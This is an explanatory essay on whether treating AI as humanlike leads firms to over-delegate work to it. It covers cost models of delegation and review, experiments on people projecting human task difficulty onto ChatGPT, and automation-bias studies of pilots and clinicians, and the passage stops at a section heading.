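# Does seeing AI as humanlike lead firms to delegate too much to it?

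## What it means for a firm to delegate too much to AI

Firms now give AI systems work that employees used to do, such as reading invoices, answering customers, drafting budgets and writing code. Many of these systems are AI agents, which take actions in software over several steps, such as looking up a record, changing it and sending a message. A firm that uses one has to decide which tasks to give it, what it may do without approval, and how carefully a person checks the results. Many of these systems also resemble people in some way. They chat and use the word "I", and some firms give them a name and a job title. Does that resemblance lead firms to delegate more than the systems' reliability justifies?

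Over-delegation means giving AI a task, or authority over it, when the system's measured reliability makes another arrangement cheaper or safer. Measured reliability is the share of cases the system gets right in tests on the firm's own kind of task. A bad outcome is weak evidence of over-delegation, because a firm can be right to use a system that errs once in fifty cases even though it will eventually make an embarrassing mistake. A year without problems does not show that the firm chose well either.

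Outsiders seldom see an agent's error rate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, and only nine had reported results on capability benchmarks. For 23, the index found no information about third-party testing. Even a published benchmark score would not tell a firm how well the agent handles its own invoices. Deployment data mostly stays inside companies, and some companies do not collect it in a usable form. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams running agents, three quarters of which worked without a benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers. In the paper's wider survey, only 39% compared the agent with existing software or with people doing the same job, so the human error rate is often missing too.

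Some published figures appear to measure reliability but don't. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, defines *Autonomous Resolution* to include both "hard" and "soft" resolutions. A hard resolution usually needs the customer's confirmation. The system records a soft one when the customer leaves without asking for more help, so a customer who gave up would also be counted.

Even a fair test requires someone to decide what counts as correct. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent compares six supplier invoices line by line with purchase orders and goods receipts, and posts only the ones that match. It passes if it posts exactly the right invoices and lists the discrepancies without error. An agent that handles five of the six invoices correctly therefore fails the task, even though it is right on 83% of them.

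### Four decisions that go by one name

"Delegation" covers at least four decisions: whether to automate a task, which system to buy, how much authority to give it, and how to review its output. A firm can get any one of these wrong and the others right.

*Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) includes some of this separation in an economic model of AI products. The buyer picks a product, the product limits how much the AI may do alone, and the user then chooses how much work to delegate within that limit. A hospital could buy a claims-review system with templates, activity logs and permission settings, and still require a person to approve every claim. Another provider could let a customer-service AI edit records and close routine cases while giving users few tools to monitor it.

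*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Heath Ledger that extracts the vendor, amount and due date from each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts an approval memo. It can request missing documents or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but it cannot release the payment, which needs a manager's sign-off. The firm has automated most of the task while giving the agent limited authority, and catching the agent's mistakes now depends heavily on how carefully the manager reads the memo.

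Overreliance is a narrower term than over-delegation and applies to that last step. It means accepting AI errors that a reasonable check would have caught. Studying it therefore reveals little about why the firm bought the system. In their experiment, Wiles and colleagues separately measured the errors managers caught, their requests for further review, the authority they would grant AI, and their choice between hiring staff and investing in the system.

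Firms can easily overlook how much authority they give an AI because it may be set in a settings menu. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run in the background without it. Whoever configures such an agent can change how much the firm has delegated long after the firm bought it.

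### Three things that go by "humanlike"

Perceived humanlikeness, also called anthropomorphism, is the extent to which a person sees an AI system as having human traits such as feelings, personality or a human kind of ability. Humanlike design means giving the system features that encourage this perception, such as a name, a conversational tone, a voice or the use of "I". Employee framing means describing the system as a staff member, with a name, a job title or a place on the organisational chart. People often cite studies of one of these three as evidence about another.

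Research on humanlike AI uses its terms inconsistently. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, use "anthropomorphism" for what users perceive and "anthropomimesis" for what developers build in. They cite a review of 57 robot studies that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, though studies most often gave none. They also argue that the usual measures don't clearly separate perception from design. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction for chatbots. But *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) uses "humanlikeness" only for design choices, so comparing papers by keyword can mislead.

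Humanlike design does not reliably make people see an AI as humanlike. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a decision-support AI that differed in name, photo and tone. The version people saw accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike they rated it, mostly because of tone. In *CompanionSim* (2026), some humanlike behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have personal relationships, lowered the ratings. So if making a chatbot friendlier does not change how much people rely on it, perceived humanlikeness may still affect reliance, because the friendlier tone may have barely changed how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

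Employee framing is even further removed from seeing AI as humanlike. An "AI employee", as Wiles and colleagues use the term, often runs on the same technology as any other agent but differs in its formal role. A manager can accept that the system has a place on the organizational chart without believing that it has a personality. The label might instead work through perceived accountability, meaning whom people hold responsible for an error. This is distinct from who must answer for the error, since a firm cannot discipline software.

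### When handing over the task pays

Suppose an AI system gets a share p of cases right and a person gets a share q right. Each case costs cA with the AI and cH with the person, and each error costs the firm L. Without review, the AI's expected cost per case is cA + (1 − p)L, and the person's is cH + (1 − q)L. The AI is cheaper when

p > q − (cH − cA)/L

A firm can save money by delegating to an AI that is less accurate than the person, as long as the gap in accuracy is no more than the saving on each case divided by the cost of an error. A fairly inaccurate system can therefore be worth using when errors cost little, but the system has to be nearly as accurate as the person when they cost a lot.

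L is usually the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call it the price of error, the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. For medical diagnosis, they get $333 by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, roughly 1 in 1,500 on their assumptions. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so it surely understates the total cost of an error, but it shows how a firm could begin to estimate L.

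A hypothetical firm processes invoices. A clerk costs $6 an invoice and gets 98% right, while the AI costs $0.50 an invoice. Each wrong invoice costs the firm $200, so using the AI saves money only if its accuracy is above 0.98 − 5.50/200, or 95.25%. A manager who believes the AI is right 97% of the time delegates the work to it, expecting a total cost of $6.50 an invoice against $10 for the clerk. If a test would have shown 93%, the AI's expected cost is actually $14.50, and the firm loses $4.50 an invoice instead of saving the $3.50 the manager expected.

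If the firm adds a reviewer who costs r per invoice and catches a share d of the AI's errors, the total cost per invoice becomes cA + r + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. With r at $2 and d at 0.6, the total for the AI with 93% accuracy is $8.10, so delegating saves the firm money again.

| Arrangement | Cost per invoice if the AI is 97% reliable | Cost per invoice if it is 93% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $10.00 | $10.00 |
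| AI without review | $6.50 | $14.50 |
| AI with review that catches 60% of errors | $4.90 | $8.10 |

In the middle column, review is the cheapest arrangement even if the AI is 97% reliable. Dropping the check would make sense to the manager only if they believed the figure was above roughly 98.3%. So if a firm like this one skips review, overestimating the AI's reliability may be only part of the reason.

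The result also depends heavily on d, the share of errors the reviewer catches. At 93% reliability, the reviewer has to catch about 46% of the errors for the AI to beat the clerk, which real reviewers may not manage. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, fitted a similar model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases and inferred a detection rate of about 9%. In the invoice firm, a $2 review with that detection rate would save $1.30 an invoice, less than it costs. The figure comes from one clinician under a strict standard (all 14 possible findings had to match the experts' labels), so it doesn't transfer to invoices, but it is a reason not to assume that human reviewers catch most errors. Their model also includes the cost of redoing caught errors and the chance that the person redoing them makes a mistake. Including both raises the $8.10 to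 $8.52.

A firm need not check every answer, but it needs to know which ones to check. Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need quite different amounts of staff time. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach the same 76% target with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review only 29.6%.

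An AI's own confidence may help a firm rank cases, but it cannot replace measuring how reliable the AI is. On hard questions about financial tables, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) released answers once an AI verifier's confidence reached 0.90, and 13.46% of the released answers were wrong.

With agents, a later action may also build on an earlier mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for how much authority to delegate. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected harm from each of them is h(1 + βa), where β measures how fast errors spread. When h is below the review cost c, the firm minimizes its total cost by leaving a share (c − h)/(2βh) of actions unreviewed, capped at 1. In one worked example, h is a third of c. The firm should then review nothing if errors don't spread, but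 about a fifth of the actions if they do. The formula assumes perfect review, which the X-ray example gives some reason to doubt.

### What would show that humanlikeness is to blame

A firm can over-delegate by this rule for reasons unrelated to how human the AI seems. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who knows the AI's exact success rate may still delegate too much and check too little, because the worker saves effort while the institution bears most of the loss. Overestimating the AI makes the problem worse. An outside observer may not be able to tell whether a worker who over-delegates has overestimated the AI.

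To show that humanlikeness distorts decisions, a study must keep the system and the evidence of its reliability the same, change only the appearance or label, and find that decisions get worse. Comparing existing firms cannot show this because, as Wiles and colleagues point out, organisations choose both their AI systems and how they describe them. A firm with "AI employees" may therefore differ from other firms in its software as well as its label. Their experiment avoids this problem by giving managers identical documents with planted errors and changing only the description of who, or what, drafted them.

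The evidence of reliability has to stay fixed because a fluent, personable system may also be newer and better, in which case trusting it more is reasonable. The decision also has to get worse. Many studies of humanlike AI measure only trust, but higher trust can improve a decision. If the invoice system were 96% reliable and no reviewer were available, a friendly tone that persuaded a hesitant manager to use it would save the firm money.

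Humanlikeness could distort the calculation in several ways. It could inflate the manager's estimate of p. Without changing that estimate, it could make the reviewer less careful, which lowers d. It could also make an error feel like somebody else's fault, so that the reviewer acts as if L were smaller. Humanlike design does not always raise the estimate of p. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people found the humanlike versions more human but judged their competence no differently.

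There are four competing explanations for firms' errors in delegating to AI. The first is that seeing AI as humanlike is itself a cause, partly through human projection, which means predicting what AI will get right from what people find easy or hard. The second is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, which can affect people whether or not the machine seems human. The third is that managers and workers over-delegate because they gain from it, whatever they believe about the system. Fourth, some researchers think firms usually err by delegating too little, often because of algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm even when it outperforms them, frequently after seeing it make a mistake.

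## The case that seeing AI as humanlike leads to over-delegation

A finance director who has watched a new accountant answer a difficult tax question can usually assume, without checking, that the accountant can add up a column of figures. The same assumption about AI can go badly wrong, because AI systems sometimes fail at work that people find easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, which passed an exam from a business-school course but failed to count the r's in "strawberry".

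On this view, firms over-delegate because managers judge AI as they would a person, the only all-purpose worker they know. They assume that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for AI as for people, so they expect an AI that succeeds at a hard task to succeed at easier ones. A manager can make this mistake without being careless or believing that the system has feelings. More experience may not correct it, because managers interpret each new result through the same assumption. A name or a chatty tone makes the assumption feel more natural, so humanlike design could make over-delegation worse.

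Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers even though they know computers aren't people. In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people see human traits in things mainly when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to predict something unfamiliar, or when they lack company. A manager working out what a new AI system can do wants to predict its behavior, and probably knows far more about people than about language models. The way AI is presented can strengthen this tendency. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions were more inclined to attribute intentions and memory to them, although the effects on reliance in a follow-up study were less clear.

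To predict which tasks a manager will wrongly delegate, the argument also needs a theory of how people generalize from one result to the next.

### How a success on a hard task misleads a firm

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with how people judge one another. In their "ability model", the chance that someone completes a task rises with their ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Designers of school tests use such models to turn right and wrong answers into a single score.

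In such a model, a sensible manager gives the most weight to successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones, because these best distinguish strong workers from weak ones. Suppose a strong clerk completes 99% of easy account reconciliations and 60% of hard ones, while a weak clerk completes 90% and 10%. The strong clerk is six times as likely as the weak one to complete a hard reconciliation, but only 1.1 times as likely to complete an easy one. The weak clerk is ten times as likely to fail an easy reconciliation, but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one.

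That is good judgement about clerks. It becomes a mistake about AI through human projection, which Dreyfuss and Raux write as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the manager knows which tasks are hard for the AI. At 1, the manager assumes that the tasks that are hard for the AI are exactly the ones that people find hard.

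Suppose a firm has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. Its staff get 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 66% of both right. If people and AI cost the same, the firm should use AI only for the hard tasks. If it starts that way with λ at 1, it compares the AI's 66% with the staff's 23% on those tasks and concludes that the AI has more ability. In the ability model, a more able worker is better at everything, so the firm gives the AI the easy tasks too.

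Results on the easy tasks then get worse, but the firm still explains all of the AI's performance with one ability score. In the usual logistic version of the model, with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the best-fitting score implies that the AI correctly completes about 90% of the easy tasks and 42% of the hard ones. Both estimates are wrong, but they are higher than the staff's success rates, so the firm keeps using AI for everything.

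If the firm had started with the easy tasks, the AI's 66% would have looked poor compared with 78%, and the firm would have dropped AI. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in general, a firm that projects fully never settles on using AI for just one kind of task, even when that is the most profitable arrangement. Using no AI is always stable, because a firm that never tries AI gets no evidence that would change its mind. When the technology improves over time, such a firm adopts AI later than it should and then uses it for too many tasks.

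The result holds only if the firm never questions its single ability score, even though comparing the AI's 66% with the staff's 78% on easy tasks would reveal the problem. Real firms may sometimes be this inattentive, since three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set. But a firm that sorted its results by type of task would have the information it needs to correct the mistake, even if all its staff thought of the AI as a colleague.

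### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, and human difficulty barely predicted which ones it missed. It missed roughly a fifth of the easy problems and about the same share of the hard ones.

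They then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers, and another 222 for predictions of a randomly chosen person's answers. Neither group was told about the other, so the task didn't prompt anyone to compare people with AI. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

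Participants' predictions fell half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for people. This might mean that they only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. It might also be because they thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics overall, with an average prediction of 80% against 64% for a person, and anyone who rates a solver highly will expect it to cope fairly well with hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people. Their predictions for people fell by 3.5 points for each ten-point rise in difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

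People also learned from ChatGPT's results much as they would from a person's. After making a prediction, each participant saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem and could revise the prediction. The estimates imply that success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest. Failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

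This is good evidence that people use how hard a task is for humans to predict how well AI will do it. It doesn't show that a humanlike appearance makes them do so, because everyone in the AI group saw the same ChatGPT.

Whether projection is a mistake also depends on the system. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points for each ten-point rise in human difficulty, nearly the slope that people expected of ChatGPT. Someone who projected from human difficulty would have been too optimistic about Bard overall but roughly right about where it would do worse. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because human performance is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about an AI system.

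### Morgan and the black box

In August 2024 Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a humanlike presentation makes people adopt AI for everything. They used the success rates from the example above. People do better on the "easy" set of problems, and the AI does better on the "hard" set. Each participant made 60 practice decisions, 30 from each set in random order. For each problem they chose a random person or the AI, saw whether their pick had solved it, and earned three cents if it had. They then made one final decision, worth up to $2, about who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

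For some participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions used the active voice. For others, it was a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice and without reference to a human. With Morgan, 34% of 59 participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of 58 with the black box (p = 0.016). Fewer participants found the best split with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%; p = 0.046).

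| Final decision | Expected share of problems solved | Share choosing it with Morgan | Share choosing it with the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 72% | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 66% | 34% | 15% |
| People for everything, or AI for easy problems only | 50.5% or 44.5% | 11% | 12% |

Full adoption therefore lowered a participant's expected accuracy by six percentage points, or 1.2 of the final 20 problems. The black box improved expected accuracy by only about one point when averaged over everyone in each group. The mistake was common but did fairly little harm, because using AI for everything was still much better than using people for everything.

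Full adoption might not be a mistake in a firm, because the experiment left out the cost of labour. In the invoice firm described earlier, a clerk costs $5.50 more per case than the AI. A 12-point gap in accuracy on easy tasks outweighs that saving only if each error costs more than about $46. Full adoption would lose the firm $18.50 on every easy task if an error cost $200, but would be the right decision if an error cost $20.

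### How much weight the experiment can bear

The groups were small. About 20 people chose full adoption with Morgan and 9 with the black box. If three of the 20 had chosen differently, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Based on the standard error that Dreyfuss and Raux report, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 35 percentage points.

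These 117 people were also a second sample. Raux (2024) filed a preregistration, a public plan made before data are collected, titled *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*. Raux planned for 150 to 160 people in each group and predicted that Morgan would make full adoption more common and the best split rarer. The groups in the first sample had 150 and 159 people. Full adoption was more common with Morgan, but the best split was no rarer. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which set of problems people find harder, so they collected the second sample with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school".

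Their explanation is plausible, and the effect on full adoption encouragingly appeared in both samples. But the first sample is a problem for the argument. Participants had four options, so if the black box made full adoption rarer without making the best split more common, some people must have moved to one of the two worst options, which score at least 15 points below full adoption. The humanlike AI may therefore have improved decisions on average in the larger sample, even though it increased over-adoption.

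Another problem is that the black box group had apparently not been told whether the black box was an AI, since the preregistration mentions participants "who suspect the black box to be an AI". If so, the study compared a humanlike AI with an unexplained device, but the argument needs a comparison with a plain AI. Before practising, people expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones, against 75% and 63% for the black box. Some of that optimism could come from what they had heard about AI. The treatment also combined a name, a logo, a typing effect and a writing style, so the study cannot separate their effects. Giving an AI a humanlike name may do nothing by itself, as the small effects in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* suggest.

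When Dreyfuss and Raux held initial expectations constant, full adoption was still about 20 points more common with Morgan, so optimism at the start does not explain the whole gap. They also found a sign of projection. People seem to have treated Morgan's abilities on easy and hard problems as more closely linked than the black box's. In the first sample, participants who ended up rating Morgan ten points higher on easy problems rated it 2.6 points higher on hard ones. For the black box, the figure was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

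The average beliefs fit the theory less well. After 60 rounds, participants thought Morgan solved 71% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, whereas the logistic model with full projection predicts beliefs of 90% and 42%. They had mostly learned that Morgan was equally good at both. Their remaining error was to underestimate people on the easy problems, rating them at only 72%, about the same as Morgan. Some of the over-adoption may reflect this near tie, since a participant who sees no difference between two workers has little reason to split the job between them.

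ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model. Dreyfuss and Raux tested GPT-4 on the same problems, and it solved nearly all of the easy ones and, by their estimates, roughly 90% of those as hard as the hard set. With GPT-4 in place of Morgan, full adoption would have been the best choice. The argument still applies to any work where AI has a similarly uneven record, but a firm has to find out which work that is, and the answer changes as models improve.

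The participants were also people taking an online survey alone, not firms, and Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often firms over-adopt. In a study of professionals that they cite, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that management consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse when they misjudged whether a task lay within its abilities. This shows that trained staff make errors of this general kind, but consultants could overrate GPT-4 without thinking of it as humanlike.

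### When the task has no right answer

Many decisions that firms give to AI agents have no single correct answer. For example, how much stock to hold depends partly on how much risk the firm wants to take. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make choices of this kind with small sums of money, such as how much to bet or how much to give a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

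Participants also expected the AI to share their own preferences. Those who chose a high number tended to predict a high number for GPT-4o, although all of them were predicting the same answer. People with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. When He and colleagues later asked 300 new people to predict other people's choices, the tendency to expect others to choose as they did was about as strong, which fits the idea that people carry over a habit from dealing with humans. These predictions were much more accurate, though, because people choose roughly as others expect.

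He and colleagues did not let anyone delegate, so the claim that wrong predictions lead to over-delegation rests on a model. In it, a manager can study a case at some cost, fall back on a default, or leave the decision to AI. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the firm's ideal. Suppose the default loses 1 unit on average, and the AI's decisions are always 2.2 units off, for a loss of 4.84. A manager who expects the AI to be only half that far off still expects to lose 1.21, more than with the default, and sensibly does not delegate.

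Now a new version of the AI is only 1.8 units off. The manager expects to lose 0.81 and delegates whenever the effort of studying the case outweighs that loss. The actual loss is 3.24, more than three times the loss from the default. The improvement leaves the firm worse off because it leads the manager to delegate to an AI that still does worse than the default. A manager with accurate expectations would have used neither version.

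If this is right, over-delegation could be worst for systems that have recently become good enough to seem reliable. But the model assumes the size of the misperception, and the experiment covers only GPT-4o and ten stylised problems. He and colleagues expect that newer models may come closer to what people predict. They think people's tendency to expect AI to share their preferences is more likely to last, because a single AI answer cannot match the differing preferences of everyone who relies on it.

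### Generalising across subjects

School mathematics is a narrow field, but a firm may use the same language model for contracts, spreadsheets and customer emails. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of how people generalise, collected using questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law and reasoning puzzles. For each example, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate.

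For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers judge an AI by a single ability score. Dreyfuss and Raux reconcile the findings by suggesting that people think of ability as specific to a field, so they infer something about skill in physics from skill in mathematics, but little about skill in literature. If so, all-or-nothing adoption would happen more within a department than across a whole firm. A good answer about tax might lead the finance director to let the AI do the bookkeeping, but not write the job advertisements.

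Where people do generalise, a better model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user might correctly restrict the first to arithmetic, where it is always right, and trust the second with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among the subjects, the second model gets a third of them wrong.

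Vafa and colleagues then combined a statistical model of people's generalisations with answers from language models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes mattered little, but worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers. For a firm, this means these generalisations do the most damage in work where accuracy matters most.

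The study by Vafa and colleagues supports the claim that people misjudge where AI will succeed. In their summary of it, He and colleagues add that people are good at predicting where another person will succeed. But Vafa and colleagues did not vary how humanlike the model seemed. Participants judged unnamed language models from plain questions and answers.

A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found little projection in what people were willing to pay to use an AI tool. The 577 participants saw the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to forked diagrams with more boxes. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

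If participants had judged the AI tool as they would a person, failures on simple diagrams should have lowered their bids more than failures on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of failures mattered more, and bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell further after easy failures, so judging AI like a person may have affected their expectations without changing their bids much.

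This is a weaker test of projection than the mathematics experiments. Drawing seven boxes is not much harder for a person than drawing three, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux compared problems that almost everyone solves with problems that most people fail. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, and a similar summary could make a manager less inclined to read meaning into any one error. In a separate experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux found that strange-looking errors put people off using AI, but that is too little delegation.

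### Does carry-over need humanlikeness?

People may carry expectations of an AI from one task to another without thinking about human ability. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each task, and participants decided each time whether to accept its output or act on their own.

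Participants partly carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Participants then updated slowly, changing their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. These beliefs were the main influence on whether they accepted the AI's output, so seeing the AI do well on grammar could lead people to accept poor travel plans for some time.

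Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting expectations of the AI between tasks as the rational choice, which seems too strict. A system that is excellent at grammar probably comes from a competent developer, which is some reason to expect better travel advice from it. Participants' slowness to correct their expectations is harder to defend, because by then they had direct evidence of how the AI performed on the current task.

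This result doesn't depend on how hard the tasks are for people. People don't generally think of travel planning as an easier version of grammar checking, so the carry-over looks more like a general good impression than an inference from hard tasks to easy ones. Similar effects occur with software that doesn't seem human. Biswas and colleagues report that Richardson and colleagues found that a poor forecast from one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

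Manoli and colleagues, whose work Biswas and colleagues also review, found that harmful behaviour by one AI system lowered people's opinion of AI systems in general more than harmful behaviour by one person lowered their opinion of people in general. Participants seem to have treated AI as a single kind of thing, rather than thinking of each system as an individual, as they would a colleague.

A tool's abilities can differ from a person's without confusing anyone. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which far exceeds people at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation. People know this, so they don't ask a calculator to write a letter. A chatbot may confuse people because its weaknesses are hard to see, and its humanlike manner may matter only because it leads people to guess wrongly where those weaknesses are.

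The theory of Dreyfuss and Raux allows for both possibilities. They derive the weight λ from a person who starts with the guess that AI difficulty matches human difficulty and then gets some noisy evidence about the AI:

λ = σs² / (σs² + σH²)

Here σs measures the noise in the evidence, and σH measures how unsure the person is of the initial guess. If the two are equal, λ is 0.5, so the person projects half of human difficulty onto the AI because they know little about it, even if it looks nothing like a human. A humanlike design could make the person surer that the AI resembles people. If it halved σH, λ would rise to 0.8.

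Better evidence reduces projection. If a firm tested the AI on each type of task and cut the noise to a third of its original level, λ would fall to 0.1 for the plain AI and about 0.3 for the humanlike one. Testing would remove most of the projection in both cases, but the firm with the humanlike AI would need more testing to reach the same accuracy.

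## The case that people over-trust machines whether or not they seem human

People relied too heavily on machines long before any machine could hold a conversation. Pilots over-relied on warning displays and doctors on software that reads heart traces, though neither tool seemed human. On the rival view, humanlikeness isn't needed to explain why firms over-rely on AI. If a firm removed the name and friendly tone from its invoice agent, managers would still approve bad payments because the agent would still usually be right.

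Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a manager overlooks a duplicate invoice because the approval memo drafted by the agent Heath Ledger doesn't mention it. A commission error means following a wrong prompt from the aid although better evidence was available, as when a manager approves $9,600 because the memo describes the amounts as matching, when the attached purchase order is for $6,900. Complacency is the habit of monitoring a machine less than its reliability warrants. It can go unnoticed for months because it does harm only when the machine fails.

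Checking less can be reasonable, because a review is sometimes not worth the effort. To show a bias, researchers need a task where checking is easy and would have given the right answer.

### Students, pilots and a false fire warning

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator. Half had only the gauges, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft and prompted them to act. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were completely reliable, and warned the students with the computer that it was very reliable but could be wrong. Whenever the computer and the gauges disagreed, those students could find the right answer by reading the gauges.

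Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with a computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students with only gauges missed 3% of the same events. When the computer prompted an action that the gauges contradicted, students took that action about 65% of the time.

The omission result is stronger evidence because both groups faced the same events. The 65% error rate has no direct comparison, since students without the computer never received a false prompt. Still, people who miss only 3% of events when they read the gauges themselves would probably make few of these errors without a false prompt.

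For a firm, the equivalent figure is the share of errors a reviewer catches. The students caught about 59% of the events the computer missed, but resisted only about 35% of its false prompts. The invoice firm with the 93% reliable AI needed a reviewer who caught about 46% of errors. A reviewer like these students would catch enough of the AI's omissions but not enough of its false prompts. Reading invoices is different from watching gauges, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a confident wrong memo may be more dangerous than an incomplete one.

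Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, also described in Aviation Today, the crew-alerting display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, but nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers make it harder to defend the shutdowns as caution on the grounds that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing an engine.

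Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots flying with automated cockpits tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected, even when the cues were absent. A manager who didn't compare an invoice with its purchase order might likewise sincerely report having done so. A firm therefore shouldn't rely on asking reviewers how they check.

People also over-trust medical software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias. They pooled a few of the medical studies and estimated that people were about 26% more likely to make a wrong decision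 when clinical software gave them wrong advice than when they had no software.

Some published rates look much lower. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians dropped a correct decision to follow the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. This rate can't be compared directly with the students' 65%, because it counts only people who reached the right answer and then changed their minds, while the 65% counts everyone who went along with a false prompt, including those who never looked at the gauges. A firm that measures only changes of mind will miss the reviewers who never formed an opinion.

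### What makes the bias worse, and what training changes

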